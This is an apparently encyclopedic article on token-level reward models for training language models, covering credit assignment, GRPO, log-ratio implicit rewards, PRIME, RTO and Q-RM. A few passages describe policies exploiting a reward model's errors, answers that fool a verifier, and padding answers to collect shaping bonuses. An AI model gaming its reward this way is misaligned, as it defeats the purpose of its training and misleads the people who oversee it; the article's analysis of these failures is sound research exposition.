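# Token-level reward models: scoring every token of a language model's reasoning

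## Reward, value and advantage for a single token

A token-level reward model scores a language model's output one token at a time. A token is the unit of text the language model emits at one time, which can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. The scores are mainly used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, receives rewards for them and becomes more likely to write what earned higher rewards. Two alternatives to token scores are coarser. An outcome reward is one score for a whole answer, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. A step-level process reward model (step-level PRM) scores each step of the reasoning, often a line of working.

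Researchers disagree about whether to score the final outcome, each step or each token. Advocates of finer scores point to the length of the answers. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Marking a 20,000-token answer "wrong" gives very little information about where the reasoning failed. Dividing responsibility for the final result among the tokens or steps that led to it is the problem of credit assignment, and token scores divide it most finely. Advocates of step scores reply that a token is too small a unit to score reliably, and advocates of outcome rewards distrust any learned scorer because a model in training can find and exploit the scorer's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from small and mid-sized models solving mathematical problems whose final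 answers a program can check, and it may not carry over to other tasks or to the largest models.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a sequence of states and actions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version that applies to single tokens. The state s is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action a is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended, so only the choice of token is random. The language model makes that choice, acting as the policy π, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy. It ends when the policy emits a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

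The reward at a token is the score that the trainer attaches to that token. If the only score is an outcome reward R for the finished answer, every token but the last gets nothing, which Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write as

r(sₜ, aₜ) = R if aₜ ends the answer, otherwise 0.

Delayed rewards are usually not discounted. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating values, sets the discount factor to 1, so a reward after 20,000 tokens counts as much as one after 20.

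The value of a partial answer is the average reward over all the ways in which the policy might continue it:

V(s) = E[R | s].

With a reward of 1 or 0, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the policy, continuing from there, ends with a correct answer. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model. The simplest way to estimate it is Monte Carlo sampling, which generates several continuations from the partial answer and takes the fraction that end correctly.

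The Q-function is the same average after the policy has also committed to a particular next token:

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a].

The advantage is the difference between the two, and measures how much the token changed the prospects:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

For text the advantage has a simpler reading than in most of reinforcement learning. Appending a token involves no chance and no reward arrives before the end, so Q(sₜ, aₜ) is just the value of the next state, and the advantage of a token is the value after it minus the value before it. (At the last token, R takes the place of the value after.)

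All these quantities depend on the policy. A model that checks its work and catches mistakes has a higher value after an arithmetic error than one that doesn't, so the same wrong digit lowers its value less. Zhang similarly objects that different ways of continuing an answer define different quantities, yet papers tend to call them all "credit".

The policy gradient is the rule that turns these numbers into training. If J is the average reward of the policy, then

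∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the token more probable. The advantage's sign determines whether the update moves along that direction or against it, and its size determines how far. The sum needs an advantage for every token, but scoring a finished answer gives only one number for all of them. The main attraction of token scores is that they provide a separate number for each token.

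Treating the whole answer as a single action avoids the question. *CPGD* (2025) lists this response-level process and the token-level one as the two common formulations. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the response-level process allows no feedback on the choice of individual tokens. Much of the earlier practice mixed the two. Rafailov and colleagues note that, oddly, classical training from human feedback learns its reward for entire responses, while the value function and the optimisation work per token.

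PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm behind that practice, fills the places in the sum using a second network that predicts the value at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) argues that this network is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. A token-level reward model instead supplies a dense reward, which is given at several points within the answer, so that the signal reaches the token it concerns. The score may come from a model built for the purpose, or from the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities for the token, known as the log-ratio or implicit reward.

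### One wrong line

Suppose a policy begins its answer to a word problem with "12 × 7 = 74", when the correct product is 84. The line has six tokens, and the policy's chance of ending with the correct answer stays at 0.60 from the prompt through the equals sign. The next token, "7", lowers that chance to 0.05, because the policy rarely notices and corrects the error. The final "4" matches the last digit of 84 and leaves the chance at 0.05.

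| Token | Value before | Value after | Token advantage | Step advantage, copied to the tokens | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| × | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| = | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.55 | −1.22 |

The step advantage is the value after the line minus the value before it, 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55. For any step, this equals the sum of the token advantages, here six, because the values in between cancel. A step score therefore measures the total damage but not where in the line it occurred. A trainer who applies −0.55 to every token of the line makes "12" and "×" less likely as well, though neither did any harm. However, estimating six advantages is harder than estimating one, and this difficulty is the main argument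 for step scoring.

The last column comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in order to do without PPO's value network. The trainer samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each of them, and gives every token of answer i the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If six of ten rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each token of a correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.82, and each token of a wrong one gets −1.22, including every sound line before and after the mistake. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages grow when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all wrong. If the faulty answer were the only failure among the ten, its tokens would get −3.0.

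GRPO works even though giving every token equal credit looks wrong in the table. Han and Hu explain that replacing the advantage at every token with the reward of the whole answer leaves the average gradient unchanged, and that subtracting a group mean changes it only by a constant factor. For example, suppose all ten rollouts open with the tokens "12 × 7 =" and have the same length (*DeepSeekMath*'s formula divides by length). The six correct rollouts push these tokens up by 0.82 each and the four wrong ones push them down by 1.22 each, so the two totals, both 4.9, cancel. The wrong digit occurs almost only in rollouts that fail, so little offsets its downward push. GRPO therefore singles out the wrong digit by averaging over rollouts. In practice, long answers soon diverge and few rollouts share more than an opening, so some of the pushes don't cancel and remain as noise in the update.

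So the complaint against GRPO is more about wasted samples than about a wrong target. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter answers. In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue more harshly that a model that receives identical feedback on all its tokens cannot distinguish partly correct reasoning from entirely flawed reasoning. That is true within a single answer, but over many answers the model can learn the difference to some degree.

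GRPO can also use step scores. In the variant that *DeepSeekMath* calls process supervision, a step-level PRM scores each step and the trainer normalises the scores over the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. An early line therefore gets a different advantage from a late one, but the six tokens of "12 × 7 = 74" still all get the same advantage.

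### What papers mean by "token-level"

"Token-level reward" has at least three different meanings in this literature, and a reader who confuses them will misread many results.

In the strict sense, a token-level reward model has learned a score for each token, and two neighbouring tokens in the same step can get different scores. A good one would give a clearly negative score to the "7" after the equals sign and scores near zero to its neighbours. From here on, "token-level reward model" has this strict meaning.

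Other papers mean a value predicted at each token. In the example, a perfect predictor would output 0.60 four times and then 0.05 twice. These values also vary within the line, but they describe the state of the answer so far, not the effect of the latest token. The harmless "4" has the same low value as the "7" that made the line wrong, so using the values directly as rewards would penalise both equally. Subtracting each value from the next recovers the advantages, which penalise only the "7".

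Some methods score whole steps, and the trainer copies each step's score to all its tokens. CAPO (Credit Assignment Policy Optimization), whose abstract describes "deterministic token-level credits", is a clear example. A large general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the experiments with Qwen policies, lists the wrong steps in a rollout. It does this several times, and a vote over the lists reduces noise. Every token of the rollout starts with the outcome reward times a weight of 2, and every token inside a wrong step loses 1. If the answer with "12 × 7 = 74" ends incorrectly, the six tokens of that step get −1 and the tokens of sound steps get 0. If the policy recovers and ends correctly, the six tokens get +1 and the others +2. CAPO then normalises over all the tokens in the group, which rescales the numbers but leaves them equal within each step.

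Only the learned token score and the predicted value give information about individual tokens within a step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, CAPO's best variant averages 34.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 31.2% for GRPO with a rule-based outcome reward. This result is evidence that distinguishing good steps from bad ones helps, but it doesn't show whether scores should differ within a step.

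"Token-level" can also refer only to how the loss is averaged. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a "token-level policy-gradient loss", which sums over all the tokens of a group and divides by their total number. This gives long answers more weight than in the original GRPO, which first averages within each answer. The advantage is still one number per answer.

### The verifier of 2021

Researchers were scoring every token before the dispute over token-level scores began. In the OpenAI paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built a model to pick the best of many attempts at a grade-school math problem. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the problems for two passes over the data, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict after each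 token whether the solution would turn out correct. The verifier made this prediction from its output for one reserved vocabulary token, using only two extra parameters to shift and scale that output. At test time it ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the top one became the answer. On the full training set, a verifier and generator of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier.

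The target was the same at every token of a solution, but unlike the number copied across tokens in CAPO, it is a label that the verifier learns to predict. The training data contain many solutions with similar openings, only some of which reach the right answer, and the squared error that Cobbe and colleagues used is smallest when the prediction equals the share that do. After "12 × 7 =" that share would be 0.60, and after the wrong digit 0.05. A verifier trained only on final outcomes can therefore learn a value that drops partway through a line, and the paper describes it as a token-level value function. An appendix colours the tokens of five solutions by their score. In one of them, the score falls as the solution goes wrong and ends in a verdict of "incorrect" after a plain error in a sum. Cobbe and colleagues cherry-picked the five, so they only illustrate the idea.

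With this label, the verifier also learns to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When the verifier selected among solutions from the 6-billion-parameter model, results improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to solutions that fool the verifier.

Cobbe and colleagues compared this design with a verifier that predicts only once, after the complete solution. The token-level version learned more slowly at first, because predicting from a partial solution is harder and noisier. It ended up performing better, and was still improving late in training, when the single-prediction version had begun to overfit. They hypothesised that predicting throughout the solution pushes the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers.

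A later experiment in the same paper weakens the case for predicting at every token. With 20% dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting, the single-prediction verifier performed about as well as the token-level one. Much of the benefit of token-level prediction may therefore have been regularisation, which other methods can also provide. The comparison also tested only how well the verifiers rank finished solutions, not whether the token predictions are useful for training a policy.

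Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier to continue text as well as judge it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the OpenAI paper that made the case for human labels on each step, kept the per-token target in its outcome-trained baseline but dropped the text-continuation objective. The baseline scores a solution by its prediction at the final token, and its predictions at earlier tokens go unused after training. As Lambert recounts in *Reward Modeling*, models of this type came to be called "outcome reward models", although they produce a prediction at every token, and some authors now apply the name to any verifier of finished answers. He also distinguishes them from the value functions of reinforcement learning. The two can share an architecture, but an outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, while a value function learns from the current policy's own answers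 and is used to compute advantages.

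## Token rewards from outcome labels: the log-probability ratio

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier learned to predict a value at every token from nothing but labels on final answers. Work from 2024 onwards makes a stronger claim: anyone who trains an outcome reward model in the right form gets a token-level reward model with it, at no extra cost in labels or sampling. The method needs two language models, a scorer trained on outcome labels and a frozen reference model. The reward for token aₜ after the text sₜ is

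r(sₜ, aₜ) = β log [ π_score(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where β is a small positive constant. Suppose β is 0.05 and the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.60. If training on outcome labels has lowered the scorer's probability to 0.30, the token's reward is 0.05 × log(0.30/0.60) = 0.05 × (−0.693), or about −0.035. If training has raised it to 0.90, the reward is about +0.020. Tokens that training left alone get zero.

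### Deriving the score from an optimal policy

Rafailov and colleagues reached this formula by analysing direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. They assume a trainer who wants high reward but also wants the policy to stay close to the reference model, and who therefore charges the policy β log(π/π_ref) for each token. The best policy π* under this objective satisfies

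π*(a | s) = exp[ (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β ].

Here Q* and V* belong to the best policy and include the charge, so they aren't the success probabilities of the earlier example. The Bellman equation, which relates the prospects at one token to those at the next, supplies the other half:

Q*(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + β log π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁).

Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

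β log [ π*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ] = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ).

A token's log-ratio is therefore its true reward plus the change in value it causes. Over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel and V* is zero at the end, so the log-ratios add up to the total reward minus V*(s₀), the value at the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt have the same V*(s₀), so it cancels when they are compared. DPO trains on this comparison by modeling the probability that one answer beats the other as σ(difference between their summed log-ratios), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) had already used the same kind of recursion to get token-level Q-values from a reward for a whole sequence.

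On this reading, a model trained only on preferences between whole answers is also a Q-function for single tokens. Rafailov and colleagues support this with worked examples, which they call qualitative evidence. In one, they planted two errors in a summary of a post about a job offer, and the log-ratios picked out both. The derivation also relies on the strong assumption that the model is the best policy for some reward, which a model just trained with DPO need not be.

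### Writing the outcome reward as a log-ratio

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, dropped that premise. An outcome reward model usually has an extra output layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. Yuan and colleagues instead define the score of a whole answer y as

r(y) = β log [ π_score(y) / π_ref(y) ].

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so r(y) is the sum of the token log-ratios. The trainer then fits r(y) to the outcome label l (1 or 0), using any loss suited to outcome labels. With the cross-entropy loss, training minimises

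L = −[ l log σ(r(y)) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(r(y))) ].

This pushes r(y) up for correct answers and down for wrong ones. Unlike DPO, it can use a problem with only one labelled answer, because it doesn't require pairs of answers.

Now let qₜ be the running sum of the log-ratios over the first t tokens. The central proposition is that

qₜ = β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ],

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might continue from those t tokens. So qₜ is a kind of Q-value, and the reward of token t is the difference qₜ − qₜ₋₁, which is the log-ratio of that one token.

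The proof is short. The quantity exp(r(y)/β) is the product of the ratios π_score/π_ref over all the tokens. The ratios for the first t tokens are already fixed. For a later token, the average ratio under the reference model is

Σₐ π_ref(a | s) × π_score(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) = Σₐ π_score(a | s) = 1.

Starting from the last token and working backwards, every later ratio averages to 1, which leaves exp(qₜ/β).

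The proof assumes only that both models generate text token by token from the same vocabulary, that their probabilities sum to one, and that the reference model gives nonzero probability to every token the scorer could generate. It doesn't depend on a particular loss or on correct labels, so the equation would hold for a scorer trained on random labels, or for any two language models that meet these conditions. Yuan and colleagues describe qₜ as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, which here means the scorer's own r(y). The proposition guarantees that the token rewards are consistent with the scorer's scores for whole answers, but whether they are accurate depends on how well training went.

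Yuan and colleagues show that qₜ lies between the ordinary mean of r(y) over the continuations and the maximum. It approaches the mean as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks to zero. They count this as an advantage over labelling steps by Monte Carlo sampling. Marking a step as good if any continuation succeeds overrates it, while scoring it by the fraction that succeed underrates steps in hard problems, because a weak model rarely finishes those problems correctly. A score between the two may avoid both errors.

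### How the total is divided among the tokens

An outcome label applies to a finished answer, so it constrains only the sum of the token rewards. If a wrong answer of 100 tokens should total −1, the label is consistent with −1 on the wrong digit, −1 on the last token, or −0.01 on every token. All three give the same loss, and no number of additional outcome labels can distinguish them, which statisticians call an identification problem.

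How the reward is split among tokens doesn't affect which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a trainer can add Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to every reward, for any function Φ of the state, without changing which policy is best. They called this potential-based reward shaping, with Φ as the potential. In text generation, any two splits with the same total for each answer differ in this way. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial answer, so Φ can be the difference between the two splits' cumulative rewards up to that point. This difference is zero at the prompt and at the end of every answer, so the added terms cancel over each answer and every policy earns the same average reward under both splits.

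Token rewards that change an answer's total reward have no such guarantee. If a trainer adds 0.01 for every token of self-checking and never subtracts it later, extra self-checking raises the total, so the best policy will pad its answers with it.

A harmless split can still change how fast a policy learns. When the trainer credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(sₜ), so shaping has the same effect as subtracting a baseline that depends on the text so far. Depending on how good the baseline is, it can make the updates more or less noisy, but it doesn't change their average.

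Given the total reward for every complete answer, the log-ratio form allows only one way to split those totals among tokens. The totals determine the scorer's probability for every complete answer, and those probabilities determine its probability for every next token. The requirement that probabilities sum to one therefore fixes the split, without any label showing which token was at fault.

The result resembles the ordinary advantage, but the two can differ a good deal. Suppose the answer containing "12 × 7 = 74" ends incorrectly. As before, the reference model's chance of a correct ending is 0.60 up to the equals sign and 0.05 after the wrong digit. Suppose also that training has succeeded perfectly, so r(y) equals the outcome reward minus a constant for the prompt.

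| Way of splitting the reward | "12 × 7 =" | Wrong "7" | All later tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward on the last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary advantage | 0 | −0.55 | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Log-ratio, β = 1 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.08 | −0.71 |
| Log-ratio, β = 0.05 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.85 | −0.97 |

In every row, a correct answer to the same prompt would total exactly 1 more, so all four have the same best policy, but they divide the penalty among the tokens very differently. With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the wrong digit gets only about an eighth of the penalty, although we would ordinarily say it ruined the answer. The rest falls on later tokens, as the remaining 5% chance of recovery disappears. At this setting the average is close to the maximum, so a partial answer keeps most of its value as long as it can still lead to a correct answer. A token that halves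 the chance of success lowers the value by about 0.035, whether the chance falls from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal. Yuan and colleagues had eight answers per problem, and after the first few tokens most partial answers in such a dataset occur only once. For a single answer, the cross-entropy update is

β (l − σ(r(y))) × Σₜ ∇ log π_score(aₜ | sₜ),

which gives every token the same push, just as GRPO does. Differences between tokens emerge because correct and wrong answers share some of their tokens, and because the scorer generalises from one context to similar ones. The token rewards are free in the sense that nobody has to label tokens, but they contain no information about individual tokens that the outcome labels didn't already contain.

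### Choosing the best of many answers on MATH

Yuan and colleagues trained scorers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four losses. DPO and a related loss, NCA, need pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, while KTO and cross-entropy work on single answers. For training data, Yuan and colleagues sampled eight answers from the same Llama model to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems and labelled the answers by their final result. They then tested the scorers much as Cobbe and colleagues had tested their verifier, by having them pick one of N answers to each problem (best-of-N selection). The test used 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with answers from three models. Each answer's score was the lowest reward given to any of its steps.

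The main baseline was the authors' own version of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels each step by sampling continuations from it. With ten steps per answer and eight continuations per step, labelling one answer takes 80 extra samples. The comparison below gives the percentage of problems solved with 64 candidates and the mean over all nine settings (three models, each with 4, 16 and 64 candidates).

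| Scorer | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one answer) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | n/a |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Log-ratio, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Log-ratio, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, same data | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, probabilities only | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |

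Scorers trained with three of the four losses beat Math-Shepherd on average, and the cross-entropy scorer took about 39 times less computation to build, counting both data collection and training. This is good evidence that outcome labels can replace sampled step labels for ranking answers. But the cross-entropy scorer led Math-Shepherd by only 0.6 points, and two step-level PRMs released by other developers and trained on different data reached 49.1. On answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, the cross-entropy scorer's accuracy fell from 70.6% with 4 candidates to 67.2% with 64. It did better when used to weight a majority vote instead of picking a single answer, and was the best of the four scorers at this.

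Step labels did not improve the DPO scorer, which is the most striking result for the claim of "free" rewards. When Yuan and colleagues trained the scorer further on Math-Shepherd's step labels, its mean over the nine settings went from 50.4 to 50.1. (The paper prints 49.3 and 49.2, which don't match its own rows.) They caution against concluding that step labels are useless, since the labels were noisy and the training method may have been a poor choice. This second round of training used a step-level version of KTO, the loss that had done worst on outcome labels.

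Leaving out the reference model when scoring made no consistent difference to accuracy, so the numerator mostly determined how answers were ranked. The scorers were also poor at solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems before training and 25.8% after becoming the DPO scorer, so the scorer is not the optimal policy of Rafailov and colleagues' derivation. It seems better to treat the log-ratio as a convenient way to write down a reward, as Yuan and colleagues do.

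None of these experiments used token scores. Yuan and colleagues say the proposition holds for tokens as well as steps, but they summed the log-ratios over each step before ranking anything.

### The PRIME algorithm

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use the log-ratio to score single tokens during reinforcement learning. As a policy trains, its answers become less like those its reward model was trained on, and it begins to exploit the reward model's errors. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers counters this, but a step-level PRM would need new step labels each time. The log-ratio scorer in their method, PRIME, needs only outcome labels, which the trainer has already collected to train the policy.

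In the main experiment, the starting model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning on about 230,000 worked examples. Training then went as follows.

1. The trainer makes three copies of the starting model, to serve as policy, scorer and reference. The reference stays frozen. Because the scorer and the reference begin identical, every token reward begins at zero.
2. In each round the trainer draws a batch of prompts (256 in the experiments) and the policy writes K answers to each (4 by default).
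3. A program checks every answer. A mathematical answer gets 1 or 0, and a piece of code gets the share of tests that it passes.
4. The trainer drops prompts on which the policy's accuracy falls outside a chosen range. This leaves problems of middling difficulty and a better balance of correct and wrong answers for the scorer to learn from.
5. The scorer and the reference each compute a probability for every token in the remaining answers, and the trainer turns these into log-ratio rewards with β = 0.05.
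6. The trainer updates the scorer on the same answers, using the cross-entropy loss and the results of the program's check.
7. The trainer combines token rewards and outcome rewards into one advantage per token.
8. The trainer updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss, which limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and the next round begins.

Step 5 computes the token rewards before the scorer is updated on the labels for these answers. Cui and colleagues also tried recomputing them after the update, which made the scorer more accurate but hardly changed the policy's training rewards. Starting the scorer from the policy's own starting model worked better than starting it from a model specially trained on 500,000 further answers. They attribute this to a closer match with what the policy writes. When they froze the scorer, it grew less accurate as training went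 on.

The advantage in step 7 has two parts:

Aₜ = Σ_{k ≥ t} γ^{k−t} [ r(sₖ, aₖ) − b ] + [ R − mean R of the other K − 1 answers ].

The second bracket compares an answer's outcome reward R with a leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Leaving out the answer itself keeps the baseline independent of that answer. The first part subtracts b, the average token reward in the other answers, from each token reward, then sums the results from token t onwards with discount factor γ. (As printed, the paper's formula subtracts the other answers' total rewards at every token. Its version for GRPO divides each total by the answer's length, which is surely the intention here too.) Cui and colleagues compute the two parts separately because mixing the raw rewards can make training unstable.

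Suppose two of four answers are correct. The outcome part for a wrong answer is 0 − 2/3, or −0.67. Suppose also that one of its tokens has the reward of −0.035 computed earlier, all its other token rewards and b are zero, and γ is 1. That token and every token before it then have an advantage of −0.70, because the sum for each token includes all later rewards. The tokens after it have an advantage of −0.67. So even with a perfect scorer, PRIME doesn't confine the penalty to the faulty token. As with GRPO, the penalty on correct earlier tokens has to average out over many rollouts.

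Since the scorer's probabilities must sum to one, r(y) can't match the outcome labels exactly. Cui and colleagues argue that it ends up equal to the outcome reward plus a constant for each prompt. Subtracting the baseline, which is the average over answers to the same prompt, also removes that constant, and the removal is exact if the answers have equal length.

They also describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, with the running sum qₜ as the potential, and conclude that it speeds up learning without changing the best policy. But shaping is only guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if the potential has the same value at the end of every answer, which is why Rafailov and colleagues set V* to zero there. In PRIME, the running sum ends at r(y), which differs between answers, so the scorer's score for the whole answer is added to the program's score. The best policy still answers correctly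 if the scorer rates every correct answer above every wrong one, but the policy can exploit any mistakes the scorer makes.

The same extra term complicates one of the paper's comparisons. Cui and colleagues used the running sum in two ways, as a baseline that they subtract from the outcome reward and as a source of token rewards:

baseline: Aₜ = R − qₜ₋₁

token rewards: Aₜ = R + r(y) − qₜ₋₁

The policy learned better with token rewards, and the paper concludes that the scorer works better as a reward model than as a value model. But the advantages in the two versions differ only by r(y), which is the same for every token in an answer. The result therefore supports adding a learned score for the whole answer. It doesn't show that distinguishing between tokens helps, because both versions do that equally.

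The reference model is also a design choice. The average in Yuan and colleagues' proposition is taken over the reference model's continuations, so with a frozen reference, the rewards depend on what the starting model would have done next, which may be out of date once the policy has improved. Cui and colleagues tried the current policy as the reference and got similar training rewards. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also uses the current policy as the reference, but for agents that act over several turns, with a DPO-type loss and one score per action rather than per token. Its claim that PRIME works only with binary outcome rewards seems too strict, since PRIME's own reward for code is a fraction and the cross-entropy loss accepts any label between 0 and 1.

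### Reinforced Token Optimization

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer, and there the labels have to come from preferences. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, had already used log-ratio rewards in this setting, before PRIME. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model with DPO on preference pairs and then freezes it as the scorer. PPO then trains a separate policy on the reward

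β₁ log(π_DPO/π_ref) − β₂ log(π/π_ref)

at each token, where the second term is the usual charge for leaving the reference model. The last token also gets a score for the whole answer from a conventional reward model, which Zhong and colleagues include to keep answers from becoming extremely long or extremely short.

A theorem about search supports the method. If the token rewards are the log-probabilities of an ideal model, a learner can find the best answer in about A^(ξ+1) attempts, compared with A^H when each answer gets a single reward. Here A is the size of the vocabulary, H is the length of the answer, and ξ is usually much smaller than H because a strong model concentrates its probability on good answers. The theorem assumes that correct token rewards are available, and does not show whether they can be learned from preferences between whole answers.

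Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chat responses. RTO won 27.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses a language model as judge and corrects for length, while ordinary PPO won 19.5%. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, RTO scored 20.3% and PPO scored 16.2% after a correction for style. Denser rewards may not explain the whole gain, because RTO also had two sources of judgement, the DPO scorer and a separate reward model with 1 billion parameters, while PPO had a single reward model with 8 billion.

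## Separate models trained to score tokens

A log-ratio scorer is a language model, so its probabilities have to reflect both how likely a token is and how good it is. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, argue that these two goals conflict because a model can assign high probability to a bad token. They add that the reference model adds computation and can produce outliers.

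The log-ratio rewards an increase in probability rather than a high probability, but a confident mistake can still go unpunished. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.90 and the scorer gives it 0.95. With β = 0.05, the reward is about +0.003. Outliers arise because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large. If training raises a rare but harmless token from 0.001 to 0.01, its reward is +0.115, whereas the reward for a token that starts at 0.60 is at most +0.026. In one example from Chen and colleagues, line breaks get larger rewards than the numbers that decide the answer. Learning to score can also conflict with solving problems, as Yuan and colleagues' DPO scorer solved far fewer problems after it had learned to score.

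The proposed remedy is a model that only scores and never has to write.

### Q-RM

Chen and colleagues call their scorer the Q-function Reward Model, or Q-RM. It assigns a number Z(s, a), called a logit, to the token a after the text s. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

φ(s, a) = exp Z(s, a) / Σ_b exp Z(s, b),

where b runs over the vocabulary. They call φ a discriminative policy. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with the same formula, so the difference lies in the use. Nobody samples text from φ, and its training data are preferences between answers.

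The derivation resembles Rafailov and colleagues', but has no reference model. The trainer instead adds a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over tokens. The best policy under this objective satisfies

β log φ*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

Chen and colleagues then define an answer's reward as the average of its token rewards, so that long answers gain nothing from length alone. With N tokens in the preferred answer w and M in the rejected answer l, the probability that w wins is

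σ[ mean_w β log φ* − mean_l β log φ* − δ ], where δ = V*(s₀) (1/M − 1/N).

Training on this formula would require the softmax's denominator, which covers the whole vocabulary, at every token. To avoid it, Chen and colleagues write z for the largest logit at a position and split the log-probability:

log φ = (Z − z) − log Σ_b exp(Z(s, b) − z).

They prove that the last term, the normalising term, lies between zero and the entropy of φ at that position. If the best policy is nearly certain of every token, its entropy is close to zero and the term can go. The model of preferences becomes

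σ[ β (mean_w Z − mean_l Z) − γ ],

and training maximises its logarithm over the preference pairs. The offset γ collects what is left, namely δ and the difference between the two answers' average largest logits. Its true value varies from pair to pair, but Chen and colleagues fix it at 2.0, with β at 0.2.

The logits can stand in for Q-values because the softmax's denominator is the same for every token that could come next. For two candidate tokens a and b after the same text,

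Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) = β [ Z(s, a) − Z(s, b) ].

An advantage depends only on such differences, so logits can replace Q-values, up to the factor β. The published proof omits β, but this matters little because the trainer rescales the logits before using them. A Q-value already includes the rewards expected later in the answer, so the trainer doesn't have to add them up as in PRIME. In the PPO version, a second network predicts the average logit at each point, and the advantage is the token's logit minus that prediction.

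For mathematics, Q-RM's labels are correct final answers. Chen and colleagues sampled 108 answers to each training problem from nine models and paired correct answers with wrong ones, which gave about 45,000 pairs for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 95,000 for MATH. Q-RM therefore needs no more labels than an outcome reward model.

### What the approximations remove

As evidence for the entropy assumption, Chen and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.078 on GSM8K answers. They measured it on a policy initialised from Llama-2-70B-Chat, not on a trained Q-RM scorer, so the figure describes a text generator, the kind of model they wanted to avoid. The assumption also fits poorly with an objective that rewards entropy. If two wordings are equally good, the best policy under that objective splits its probability evenly between them, which gives an entropy of 0.69 at that token.

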